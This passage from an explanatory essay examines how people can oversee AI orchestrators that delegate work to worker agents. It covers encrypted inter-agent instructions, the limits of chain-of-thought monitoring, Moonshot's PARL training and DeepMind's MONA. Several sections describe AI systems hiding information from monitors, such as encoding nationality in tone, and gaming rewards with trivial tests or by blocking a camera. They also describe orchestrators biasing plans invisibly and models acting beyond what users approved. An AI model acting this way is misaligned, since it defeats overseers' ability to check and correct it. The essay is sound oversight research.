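In the transit comparison, a list that includes maintenance costs for both designs looks fair. Only someone who reads the instructions will notice that one estimate covers ten years and the other thirty. To find out whether the orchestrator did this on purpose, an overseer would have to read its reasoning, and even that might not be enough.

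A worker's instructions are the best evidence of why it acted as it did, because they are part of its context. The plan's task list is often just labels for display. Written reasoning is less dependable than instructions because a model can write down one reason and act on another.

### What Claude Code keeps

Claude Code stores more than it displays. When Claude delegates a task, the user sees one line with the worker's name and a short description, such as "code-improver(Suggest code improvements)". The worker's history includes Claude's full message, and the user can open the worker's transcript while it runs. Once a worker finishes successfully, its line disappears, and the user has 30 seconds to reopen the transcript from a menu. After that, the user has to find the transcript file. Each worker has its own, in a folder that Anthropic documents.

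These files are separate from the main conversation, so they survive when Claude Code compacts it. The user can also keep them for longer than the default 30 days.

In an interactive session, a worker waits for any workers it has started and then writes one summary. Only the summaries from top-level workers come back to the user. Suppose Claude starts three workers, each of them starts three more, and each of those starts another three. The job then involves 39 workers, but the user receives three summaries. The other 36 reports are only in the transcripts, so the user would have to open those to see most of what happened.

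Claude Code therefore nearly meets the premise for instructions, provided that someone reads the files in time. But Anthropic doesn't say in its guide whether a person can read the reasoning that resumed workers keep.

### Encrypted instructions in Codex

OpenAI's Codex also used to store an orchestrator's instructions as readable text on the user's computer. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI merged a change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads" into Codex's public code on 5 June 2026. The change reached users three days later.

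*Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), a commentary on the code, gives an example of the difference. Before the change, a log entry could read "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Afterwards, the same entry contains only ciphertext. The new process has four steps:

1. The orchestrator's model, which runs on OpenAI's servers, writes instructions for a worker.
2. The server encrypts them and sends the ciphertext to Codex on the user's computer.
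3. Codex stores the ciphertext and sends it back unchanged when it starts the worker.
4. The server decrypts it, and the worker reads the instructions as ordinary text.

Codex itself cannot decrypt the text. The change covers the message that creates a worker, later messages to it and any follow-up tasks. The user can still see which tools the worker used, which commands it ran, what code it changed and what result it returned. According to OpenAI, a user could also switch to and inspect a running worker's thread as of June 2026.

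Those records often aren't enough to explain a mistake. In the online shop whose customers paid five pence for delivery instead of £5, the log would show the second worker reading the file, adding 5 to the charge and running its test. But it wouldn't show whether the orchestrator had told this worker that the amounts were about to change from pounds to pence. If it had, the worker ignored an instruction; otherwise, the fault was in the decomposition. Someone with only the encrypted log therefore can't tell whether to fix the worker's prompt or the orchestrator's.

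OpenAI had already been encrypting the model's reasoning and the summaries that replace old parts of a long conversation. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that instructions are different because they make another agent act, while reasoning helps one model think. The distinction matters more in factored cognition. Ought accepted that nobody could see a worker's thoughts, but intended the questions passed between workers to be open to inspection. The encrypted messages are still recorded, but a user can't endorse a decomposition that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

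### Which models, and why

At first, whether instructions were encrypted depended on which version of the multi-agent feature a model used. In July 2026, a new release of Codex made the encrypted version mandatory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, stayed on the older, readable version. Sources disagree about GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported that OpenAI had apparently switched it back to readable instructions, but Vaughan's *Encrypted Subagent Delegation* listed it among the models with forced encryption.

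OpenAI gave no reason in the code change, and The Decoder was still waiting for an explanation in July. Two guesses were common:

- **Distillation.** A competitor could train a model on the orchestrator's instructions to copy how it divides work.
- **Privacy.** OpenAI already encrypts some intermediate data so that it can pass the data between requests without storing readable text on its servers.

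Privacy can explain why the servers handle ciphertext, but not why the user can't have a readable copy, since OpenAI wouldn't have to store a copy kept on the user's own computer. Preventing distillation better explains the missing copy, because it requires hiding the text from users. This is an inference, and both reasons could apply.

In June, a developer opened a public request for OpenAI to save a readable copy of the message alongside the encrypted one. The worker would still receive the encrypted version. According to Vaughan (2026), somebody has already built a modified version of Codex that does this. But if OpenAI encrypts the messages to prevent distillation, saving a readable copy would defeat that purpose. Vaughan reported that by 27 July the request was still open and OpenAI had not officially responded.

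Vaughan's most dependable workaround is to run separate Codex sessions and pass instructions between them in ordinary files. The user's own program then hands out the work, as the orchestrator would, and every instruction is readable. He also suggests a script that logs each instruction just before Codex sends it, but warns that it may capture only encrypted text.

### The GPT-6 models

The July reports about Codex don't cover the GPT-6 models, but OpenAI's guide to its API's multi-agent mode does. As of November 2026, this mode works with GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and all the GPT-5.6 models. The guide describes messages between agents as encrypted and makes no exception for any model, so even Luna's instructions seem to be unreadable in this mode.

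In the guide's example, an orchestrator creates a worker called "agent_a". A developer can read that name and see that the worker received the orchestrator's whole conversation, but the task is encrypted. The worker's message back to the orchestrator is encrypted too, which goes further than the change to Codex. The developer can still read some text from the workers, which OpenAI's sample program prints as they produce it. The developer's program also receives requests to use any tools the developer has supplied, because it has to run those tools.

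OpenAI publishes the general instructions it adds for every orchestrator and worker in this mode. Developers can therefore read the fixed part of a worker's instructions, but not the part the orchestrator writes for each task.

The Agents API, another OpenAI service for developers, may be more open. OpenAI's reference allows the field for a worker's task to contain either readable text or encrypted content, so a developer would have to check the output of a real session to see which appears. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*, the service runs on the open-source Codex program, which lets developers inspect its core logic. But reading the code that delivers a message does not necessarily reveal the message's contents.

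This table compares what a user or developer can read:

| Text | Claude Code | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra | OpenAI's multi-agent mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of subtasks | Short descriptions | Mostly a matter of inference from what each worker did | Task names |
| Instructions | Readable in local transcripts, for 30 days by default | Ciphertext | Ciphertext |
| Reasoning | Kept for resumed workers, but possibly not readable | Ciphertext | Ciphertext, with no summaries |
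| Workers' actions | Readable in local transcripts | Readable | Readable at least for the developer's own tools |

OpenAI could in principle read everything its servers decrypt and run automated checks on it. The premise that people can read the decomposition might then hold for OpenAI but not for its customers. A company that uses Codex would have to trust OpenAI to do the reading and couldn't check a disputed case itself.

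### From thinking in words to hidden reasoning

In 2023, agents seemed likely to be easy to oversee. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*, Herd (2023) discussed early agents such as AutoGPT, which prompted a language model to split the user's goal into subgoals, work on one, and then judge whether it had succeeded. He expected such agents to do much of their thinking in natural language, which he considered an enormous benefit for alignment, though not a complete solution. He also warned that development might move towards systems that don't think in natural language at all.

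Herd's optimism made sense for the agents of the time. He described a language model on its own as having a single pass to make a decision. Longer deliberation required several requests to the model, and anyone who ran AutoGPT could read the requests and replies. Later models write a long chain of thought before answering. Their reasoning is still largely in words, but the company that runs the model now decides who can read it.

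By July 2025, researchers were more cautious. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper whose many signatories included researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, gave two reasons why reading a model's reasoning can help. A model has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks because it needs the text as working memory, and it may also do so on easier tasks even though it doesn't have to.

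"Chain of Thought Monitorability" describes reading a model's reasoning as a fragile opportunity for oversight. Further training on results could make the reasoning harder to read, and new kinds of model might reason without text. Process-based supervision, which trains a model to produce reasoning that overseers like, could also teach it to hide what they don't like.

Reasoning is faithful if it reveals what actually led to the answer. To measure this, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note about what a professor thinks the answer is. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Roughly, they estimated

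P(reasoning mentions the hint | the hint changed the answer).

The result was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have quite different rates.

A rate of 25% would make clean reasoning weak evidence of a clean plan. Suppose 10% of an orchestrator's plans are biased, and its reasoning mentions the bias in a quarter of those cases and never raises a false alarm. If a reviewer reads the reasoning and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the plan is biased is

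(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

The reviewer has only reduced the risk from 10% to 7.7%. But when the reasoning does mention a bias, the reviewer learns something the list or the instructions might not show.

Reasoning can also be useful without being a complete account. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second model could detect particular behaviours from a model's reasoning. Monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers who use OpenAI's multi-agent mode can't run such a monitor themselves, because they receive the reasoning only in encrypted form. The mode also doesn't support the readable reasoning summaries that OpenAI's interface can otherwise provide.

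### An experiment with a secret coordinator

Workers, as well as users, may not know what an orchestrator is doing. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, studied teams whose members didn't know they had an orchestrator. Each of the 365 runs had five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and lasted 15 turns.

Fukui compared teams with an open leader, teams with a secret coordinator and teams of equals. At set points, the secret coordinator edited and redistributed the group's messages. The workers saw this only as an announcement of updated team policy. Some teams of each kind also received a long list of ethical rules.

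In 180 of the runs, the agents lived in a shared house where an automated system made increasingly coercive demands. Eventually it told them to choose someone to send out into the freezing cold. Agents could speak to the group, whisper to one another, or write private notes that only the researcher could read. Fukui scored each run with a "dissociation index":

DI = z(share of actions that were private notes) + z(protective words) − z(sexual words).

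Among teams with the ethical rules, the index averaged 0.65 standard deviations above the average run with a secret coordinator and 0.34 below it with an open leader. The gap is about one standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.55). Secret coordinators spent 44% of their actions on private notes, compared with 11% for their workers.

In the other 185 runs, the teams reviewed a software specification. In 125 of these runs, Fukui planted three errors in the specification, and every team found at least one. Fukui concluded that tests of a team's output would miss the changes in what its agents write privately.

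The results may have a simpler explanation. The secret coordinator was told in its instructions that the others couldn't directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak to the group. Open leaders also wrote private notes about four times as often as their workers did (22% against 5%), nearly the same ratio as in the secretly coordinated teams. The secretly coordinated teams used slightly fewer protective words, which should have lowered their index, so nearly all of the increase must have come from private notes.

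The workers' behaviour is harder to explain this way. Workers under a secret coordinator had the same basic instructions as agents in teams of equals, but wrote private notes nearly twice as often (11% against 6%). Something in the edited messages may have affected them, but the experiment's design doesn't show what.

Several other limits make the results preliminary:

- Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting the data from the shared-house task, though before analysing it.
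- The comparison between secret coordinators and their workers wasn't among those hypotheses.
- The measures count keywords, and Fukui didn't check systematically whether the words correspond to states such as dissociation.
- The scoring also found error-related keywords in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors.
- The index and the error scores come from different tasks, so Fukui didn't show that the same run can combine disturbed private notes with a perfect review.

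The coordinator was also secret only from the workers. Fukui could read every message and note, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when an overseer can't. But an overseer who read only what the agents said to each other in this experiment would have seen little more than half of the coordinator's actions.

### A readable plan from unread reasoning

An overseer may be able to read the list of subtasks and every instruction, but not the reasoning behind them. The same gap exists in Ought's design, where the workers are people. A worker may think for several minutes before asking a sub-question, and nobody records those thoughts. The safety argument can still hold because each private step is small. If the root worker asks someone else which approach to take, that choice is also recorded as an answer that people can examine.

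An orchestrator can choose the whole approach in one private step, using far more thought than a person could fit into 15 minutes. It could act like a dishonest researcher who tries many analyses and publishes the one with the most convenient result. Suppose there are 20 reasonable ways to divide the transit comparison, and the resulting cost estimates for the second design follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of £100 million. Choosing a plan at random would add no bias on average. But if the orchestrator could predict all 20 estimates and chose the plan with the highest, it would raise the estimated cost by an average of £187 million. A reviewer could still approve every subtask, because the plan itself is reasonable and the bias comes only from how the orchestrator chose it.

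This is an extreme case, since an orchestrator usually can't predict its workers' results so well. But the orchestrator in Anthropic's Research feature can change its strategy after reading the first reports, when it needs to predict less.

A readable list and instructions still restrict a dishonest orchestrator a lot. It has to choose a plan that looks reasonable, which rules out crude tricks such as comparing ten years of one option's costs with thirty years of another's. Reviewers are more likely to miss an omission. If the orchestrator never asks how much construction would disrupt residents, a reviewer will notice only if they think of that question themselves.

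Access to the reasoning would help most against the elaborate version of the trick, in which the model compares 20 plans and predicts their results. A model probably has to write down its reasoning for a task that hard, so a monitor would have a good chance of noticing the trick. Leaving out one question doesn't take that effort, and the reasoning might never mention it. An overseer therefore loses the most from hidden reasoning when every visible subtask looks fine.

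A user who can't read the reasoning could still make the orchestrator commit to a full list of subtasks before any worker reports, and record every later change. This would prevent the orchestrator from adjusting the plan unnoticed after seeing some of the results. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason. The requirement would also slow down legitimate changes, which an orchestrator often needs to make because it can't know at the start what its workers will find.

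## Endorsed decomposition: approval of steps or reward for results

An orchestrator that compares 20 ways to divide the transit study probably has to write the comparison down, where a monitor could catch it. But the same comparison can be made earlier, during training. A developer lets a model divide a task in many ways, scores the final results, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring divisions more likely. The trained orchestrator then produces that sort of plan without comparing alternatives, so its reasoning contains nothing for the monitor to catch.

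The fifth premise of the safety argument is that people endorse the process that chose the decomposition, so a readable decomposition is not enough. If that process searched for whatever scores well, every subtask can look sensible even though nobody has approved the reason for choosing it.

### Why Ought preferred to supervise the process

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) puts the two kinds of supervision, by outcome and by process, at opposite ends of a scale. At the outcome end, a developer adjusts every part of a system according to one measure of how well the whole works. At the process end, the developer judges each part by whether it is the right thing to do, given what people understand about the task. Engineers relied on process when they trusted the James Webb Space Telescope, since they understood the plan and the modules but had never watched a similar telescope unfold in space.

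Ought's example was a person who wants to know whether to take iron supplements. A reasonable process is to clarify the question, search for studies, discard those that aren't randomised trials or whose participants were very different from the person asking, and summarise the rest. A supervisor can judge each step without knowing whether iron supplements work. An outcome-based system would instead learn from something like users' ratings of the summary.

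Ought preferred to supervise the process for two reasons. First, the outcomes of some tasks, as in the transit comparison, arrive too late to train on. Second, it was safer, because a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measure of success than to do the job. A system that isn't trained on that measure gains nothing by corrupting it.

Training on results can also change what the parts of a system mean. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess, has a component that looks like a model of the world, but its developers trained all the components together to win games, so this one need not represent the world in a way a person would recognise. Ought expected the same to happen to a sensible decomposition once someone optimised it for an overall score.

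Ought was happy to let a system divide tasks by itself, since "task decomposition is another subtask, after all." But under process-based supervision that subtask needs approval like any other. WebGPT, a system that answers questions by searching the web, falls between approving steps and rewarding results. It has separate steps for searching, extracting and summarising, but it learned its search strategies from ratings of the final answers. An orchestrator that learns from results is similar, because its workers have distinct jobs but the score determines which jobs it creates.

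The evidence on which kind of supervision works better is mixed. In mathematics, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable than one trained on final results, though OpenAI didn't know how far this would generalise. Ought admitted that in computer vision and language processing, structured systems had performed much worse than systems trained end to end.

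### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has published an unusually detailed account of how it trained an orchestrator. Its February 2026 technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, describes a feature called Agent Swarm. According to the company's launch post, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, a swarm could have up to 100 workers and make 1,500 tool calls.

Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward makes its better attempts more likely. It calls its version parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). One round goes roughly like this:

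1. The orchestrator receives a task and decides whether to work alone or create workers. It writes standing instructions for each worker, then sends it a task in ordinary language.
2. The workers run in parallel, and each returns a single message.
3. The orchestrator may create more workers, and eventually gives a final answer.
4. The training program scores the attempt, compares the score with the average for several attempts at the same task, and adjusts the orchestrator's weights accordingly.

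The workers are frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the program leaves everything they do out of the training objective. It treats a worker's report like a web page the orchestrator has read, as information and not as behaviour to improve.

Moonshot froze the workers because whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each worker did, and because training everything together was unstable. To save computing power, Moonshot started with small models as workers and switched to larger ones later.

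The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the success and quality of the final answer. The first, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating workers. Without it, training tends to end in what Moonshot calls serial collapse, where the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate gains little reward from trying, so it stops delegating before it learns how.

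Rewarding the orchestrator for starting workers created a new problem, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator could start many workers without meaningfully dividing the task. The second term, r_finish, therefore rewards the share of subtasks that workers complete. During training, Moonshot reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end the reward depended only on the final result.

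Moonshot also limited running time, which it measured in critical steps. At each stage t, the measure counts the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest worker:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t))

Suppose an orchestrator has the list of seventy information-technology companies and needs to find each company's board, which takes two steps per company. Creating a group of workers takes the orchestrator one step.

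| Plan | Total steps | Critical steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The orchestrator does everything | 140 | 140 |
| The same, plus 50 workers with pointless one-step tasks | 191 | 142 |
| Ten workers, one with 61 companies and nine with one each | 141 | 123 |
| Ten workers with seven companies each | 141 | 15 |
| Seventy workers with one company each | 141 | 3 |

Pointless workers would earn some of the reward for parallel work, and probably for finished subtasks too, since pointless tasks are easy to finish. But they don't shorten the run. Measuring the run's length favours small, even pieces, so a reward for results happens to push towards one of the limits that bound a worker.

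Moonshot chose training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as wide searches and large batches of downloads. The prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel.

The swarm outscored a single K2.5 agent on all three tests that Moonshot reported. It scored 78.4% against the single agent's 60.6% on BrowseComp (finding hard-to-find facts), 79.0% against 72.7% on WideSearch (gathering large collections of facts), and 58.3% against 41.6% on an internal test. On WideSearch, it also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast.

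The swarm's gain on BrowseComp shrinks to 3.5 points against a stronger baseline, a single agent that discarded its history whenever its context got too long and scored 74.9%. Moonshot didn't report how the swarm performed on these tests before PARL, so the scores don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having workers. Accuracy on the training tasks did rise steadily during PARL, along with the number of workers running at once.

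### How far this resembles amplification

PARL looks a lot like one step of amplification. A model learns to delegate sub-questions to frozen copies of an earlier version of itself, which work in separate contexts and return only their conclusions. But the training signal runs in the opposite direction from the one in amplification.

| | Amplification, as Christiano and colleagues built it | PARL |
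| --- | --- | --- |
| Who divides the task | An expert, or a model that imitates the expert | The orchestrator |
| What determines the split | The expert's judgement | The reward, and at the end of training only the final result |
| Who answers the sub-questions | Copies of the model in training | Frozen copies of an earlier version |
| What the helpers learn | To give the whole tree's answers directly | Nothing |

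In amplification, an expert splits the task and the resulting answers train the model, whereas PARL uses scores for the answers to train how the model splits tasks. PARL has two extra rewards, but r_parallel counts workers and r_finish counts completed subtasks, so nobody has to judge whether a subtask was a sensible thing to ask.

Spurious parallelism is a small example of what Ought was worried about. Moonshot rewarded a visible feature of good decomposition, which the orchestrator could produce without decomposing the task well. Fifty idle workers are easy to spot, but an orchestrator that learned to leave out awkward questions would be much harder to notice.

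Frozen workers offer some protection. In MuZero, training could change the meaning of every component, whereas a PARL worker that receives a request for Nvidia's board treats it as it would have before the swarm was trained. The workers also can't learn to favour whatever raises the swarm's score. Their earlier training may have rewarded results too, but not the results of this swarm.

### Later Kimi models and other orchestrators

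Moonshot seems to have kept the method. In April 2026 it raised the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 tool calls, and Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* still named PARL as the training method. By August the swarm ran on the newer Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* still described the design as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". The latter is a help page for users, so it might omit changes to the details of the reward.

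Moonshot AI's July launch announcement, *Kimi K3*, lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. Because K3's training emphasised long, difficult tasks, the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it runs into a minor problem or an ambiguous request. Moonshot doesn't connect this to the swarm, but one would expect such behaviour from a model rewarded for finishing tasks rather than for staying within what somebody approved.

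*E³-Orch* (2026) also trains only the orchestrator and keeps the workers frozen. Its reward covers performance, cost and whether the plan is complete, meaning well formed and executable. The completeness term comes closer to judging the plan itself, but a biased plan can still be executable.

An orchestrator that runs more workers at once doesn't always divide the task better. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running at once, but saved no more time through parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

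Outsiders can't tell how the orchestrators in the most familiar products learned to divide tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and called Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't disclosed whether they train the models in Codex and Claude Code to coordinate. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

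Anthropic said in 2025 that prompts were its main way of improving the orchestrator in its Research feature. Its engineers studied how skilled people do research and wrote those strategies into the prompt. This is closer to process-based supervision, since people chose the strategies because they made sense. But the engineers also kept or changed prompts based on how well the system performed, so results had some influence.

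### Judging an agent by where it ends up

Anthropic's advice to developers seems to conflict with Ought's. For agents that change files or databases over many turns, Anthropic recommends checking whether the agent reached the correct final state instead of analysing each turn, because many paths can be valid. One agent might search three sources and another ten, and both might be right, so a test that required one fixed path would fail good work. For complicated jobs, Anthropic suggests checkpoints to test whether particular changes have happened.

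The online shop that charged five pence for delivery shows the strength of this advice. An overseer could have approved both subtasks, but one complete test order would have revealed the wrong charge, whichever worker caused it.

However, such a check covers only what its author thought to include. If a worker had also switched off a fraud warning to make its own test pass, the test order could still go through at the right price.

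Anthropic wants agents to reach the right outcome "while also following a reasonable process", and its automated judge scored source quality and tool use as well as accuracy. Human testers noticed that early agents tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over more authoritative sources, a process fault that a check for a correct answer could easily miss.

Testing a finished system by its results also differs from training it on them. An occasional final-state test has little influence on how the system behaves. But when the same test determines the reward over thousands of attempts, the system learns to pass it by any route that works.

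### Training on approval instead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed a way to train on approval without prescribing which steps to take. Their method, described in *MONA*, combines short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. The essay *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces process-based supervision to Ought and Christiano, and now gives MONA as another name for it.

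In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action a that is best for the current reward and all future rewards together:

r(s, a) + expected future rewards

Here s is the current situation. MONA removes the future rewards and adds an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The overseer estimates how useful the action will be later, but must not see its actual results. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. It gets no reward for an action that helps later for reasons the overseer doesn't understand.

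Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, with the same rewards for each step:

- **Writing tests.** A model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better.
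- **Loan applications.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. A monitor penalised any mention of it.
- **A camera.** In a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one box.

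The loan experiment is the most relevant to orchestrators, because one step writes a message and the next acts only on that message. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the message. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's as needing "careful consideration". The monitor detected nothing wrong. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

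In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They gave the rewritten application to a frozen model and rewarded the writer according to that model's decision. The cheating came back because the writer learned which tone would sway the frozen model.

PARL works in basically the same way as this experiment: a model in training writes messages, frozen models act on them, and the result determines the reward. The experiment shows that freezing the models that read the messages isn't enough to prevent the writer from hiding things in them. It doesn't show that Kimi K2.5 does this, because the researchers used an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and built in a strong incentive to cheat.

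In the transit comparison, MONA would have an overseer approve the plan before any worker produced an estimate. An orchestrator would then get no extra reward for choosing the one plan in 20 that makes the second design look most expensive. The overseer would need to judge only whether the plan would help, without having a single correct path in mind. This partly answers Anthropic's point about valid alternatives.

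By design, MONA makes the model give up strategies that work but that no overseer would have approved in advance. Farquhar and colleagues gave the example of the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. They thought better monitoring was enough for the systems of early 2025, and meant MONA for much more capable systems whose cheating people might not be able to detect.

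Approving each step also does not prevent cheating within a step. The model that wrote its own tests could still write a program that only listed the expected answers. The steps must therefore be small enough for an overseer to judge, and a plan for 300 workers may be too large.

Approving an orchestrator's plans also takes human time. Moonshot's training system can run up to 100,000 agent tasks at once. If only one in a hundred of those tasks belonged to an orchestrator and a person spent five minutes on each plan, approving one batch would take about 83 hours. A developer would probably train a model to predict people's approval instead, and the orchestrator might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

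### What ordinary language restores

A defender of PARL could point out that its orchestrator still writes its subtasks in ordinary language. In one of Moonshot's examples, a user asked for a web page about 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files. The orchestrator created 32 workers and told each which file to analyse and where to save the results. It later created nine more to cut short clips. A person could read and approve that plan in a couple of minutes, regardless of how the orchestrator had learned to make it.

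Freezing the workers makes this defence stronger. If the orchestrator and workers trained together, they could develop a private code. Frozen workers can't learn one, so the orchestrator has to write instructions that an ordinary model already understands. This protection is limited because ordinary models already respond to tone, as the loan experiment shows. An orchestrator could bias a comparison of two transit designs without a private code by asking workers to "look carefully for hidden costs" in one and to "estimate the costs" of the other.

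A reviewer can catch that trick by comparing the two requests. For many commercial tasks, approving each plan before the workers start would restore most of what the premise requires. In the search for board members, a bad split mainly causes gaps or duplicated work, and it hardly matters why the orchestrator preferred groups of seven.

Approving plans one at a time is a weaker safeguard against a bias that the orchestrator has learned as a habit. Suppose a company trains an orchestrator on users' ratings of reports like the transit comparison. Reports with a firm recommendation average 0.8, and reports with serious reservations average 0.7. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall average is 0.75, and training makes the firm reports more likely because they score above it. The orchestrator could learn to skip questions that tend to produce reservations, such as the one about disruption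 to residents, and a user who sees only one plan may not notice that they are missing.

The habit would show up across many plans. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, the company could compare how often the orchestrator asks about drawbacks before and after training. If the share fell from 60% of plans to 20%, the company would have found a rule that nobody had approved, and could decide whether to keep it. Outsiders would find this harder. They can run the finished K2.5 model, which Moonshot released, and collect its plans, but they would also need the version from before PARL to see what the training changed.

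## Checkable answers: how a worker's result is verified

The sixth premise of the safety argument is that someone can check each sub-answer. Catching a bad habit in the orchestrator's plans doesn't prevent workers from giving wrong answers. In the transit comparison, the biased worker can report maintenance costs that are £40 million too high even if the plan is fair and the instructions are clear.

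### What makes an answer checkable

A sub-answer is checkable if someone can judge whether it is correct from the question, the answer and a bounded amount of further work. Without the bound, almost any answer would count as checkable, because the checker could redo the whole job.

To make this exact, fix a budget b, such as 15 minutes or 20 tool calls, and a small error rate δ. Answers to a question are checkable within b if there is a checker that never spends more than b and for which

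P(accepts | answer is correct) ≥ 1 − δ and P(accepts | answer is wrong) ≤ δ.

The checker can open whatever the answer cites, as long as it stays within the budget. Checking doesn't require knowledge of how the worker arrived at the answer, so this premise is especially useful when the workers are opaque models.

Some answers are much easier to check than others:

| Worker's answer | How to check it | What the check can miss |
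| --- | --- | --- |
| "The payment tests now pass." | Run the tests again | Anything the tests don't cover |
| "Nvidia's latest proxy statement lists these directors." | Open the statement and compare the names | Changes since the statement |
| "Most trials find that iron supplements help people like you." | Read the trials | Trials that the summary leaves out |
| "No relevant trial contradicts this." | Repeat the search, then search elsewhere | Whatever nobody thought to search for |

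Rerunning a test takes seconds, and comparing a list of names takes a minute or two. Reading 30 trials at ten minutes each takes five hours, far longer than one of Ought's workers is given. The last check has no clear stopping point, because the worker's claim covers everything it didn't find.

An orchestrator can make such answers easier to check by asking a worker to return the searches it ran along with its conclusion, so that a checker can at least spot an obvious gap. Comparing two separate searches also gives a rough estimate of how much both missed. Suppose one worker finds 20 relevant trials and another finds 16, with 12 in common. The second worker found 60% of the first worker's trials, so its 16 are probably about 60% of all relevant trials, which puts the total at about 27. Together the workers found 24, which leaves about three missing. This estimate assumes that the searches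 are independent. Two copies of one model tend to search in the same places, so their results overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

Somebody also has to check how correct answers fit together, as the online shop's delivery charge shows.

### How errors add up

Suppose an answer depends on 100 steps, each of them 99% reliable, and the errors are independent. The chance that every step is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a checker catches a share c of the errors and the system corrects them, the chance becomes

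(1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))¹⁰⁰.

| Share of errors caught | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
| --- | --- |
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A good checker matters even more in a larger tree. In the search for board members, with its 351 workspaces, a checker that catches 90% of errors would raise the chance of an error-free run from about 3% to about 70%.

These figures assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. If it wrongly rejected 5% of them, then in a run of 100 steps with one error, it would flag about five correct answers and usually the wrong one too. About five in six flags would be false alarms.

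### Ought's experiment with film reviews

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can tell whether the whole argument is sound. People did all the work. When Evans announced the results, he explained that the aim was to learn whether amplification and related methods are viable.

The material was 51 reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. For each one, an expert (someone who had read the whole review) wrote a claim that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

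The judges hadn't read the review, and each saw only one step of the argument. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and judged how likely it was to be true. Others judged how likely the main claim was, assuming all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

For comparison, other judges saw the claim with no evidence at all, or with quotations but no subclaims. The analysis used 2,722 judgments. These were the best results for each version, with settings chosen to accept few false claims:

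| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The last row looks promising for a safety check because ten of the eleven claims it accepts are true, although it rejects more than half of the true claims.

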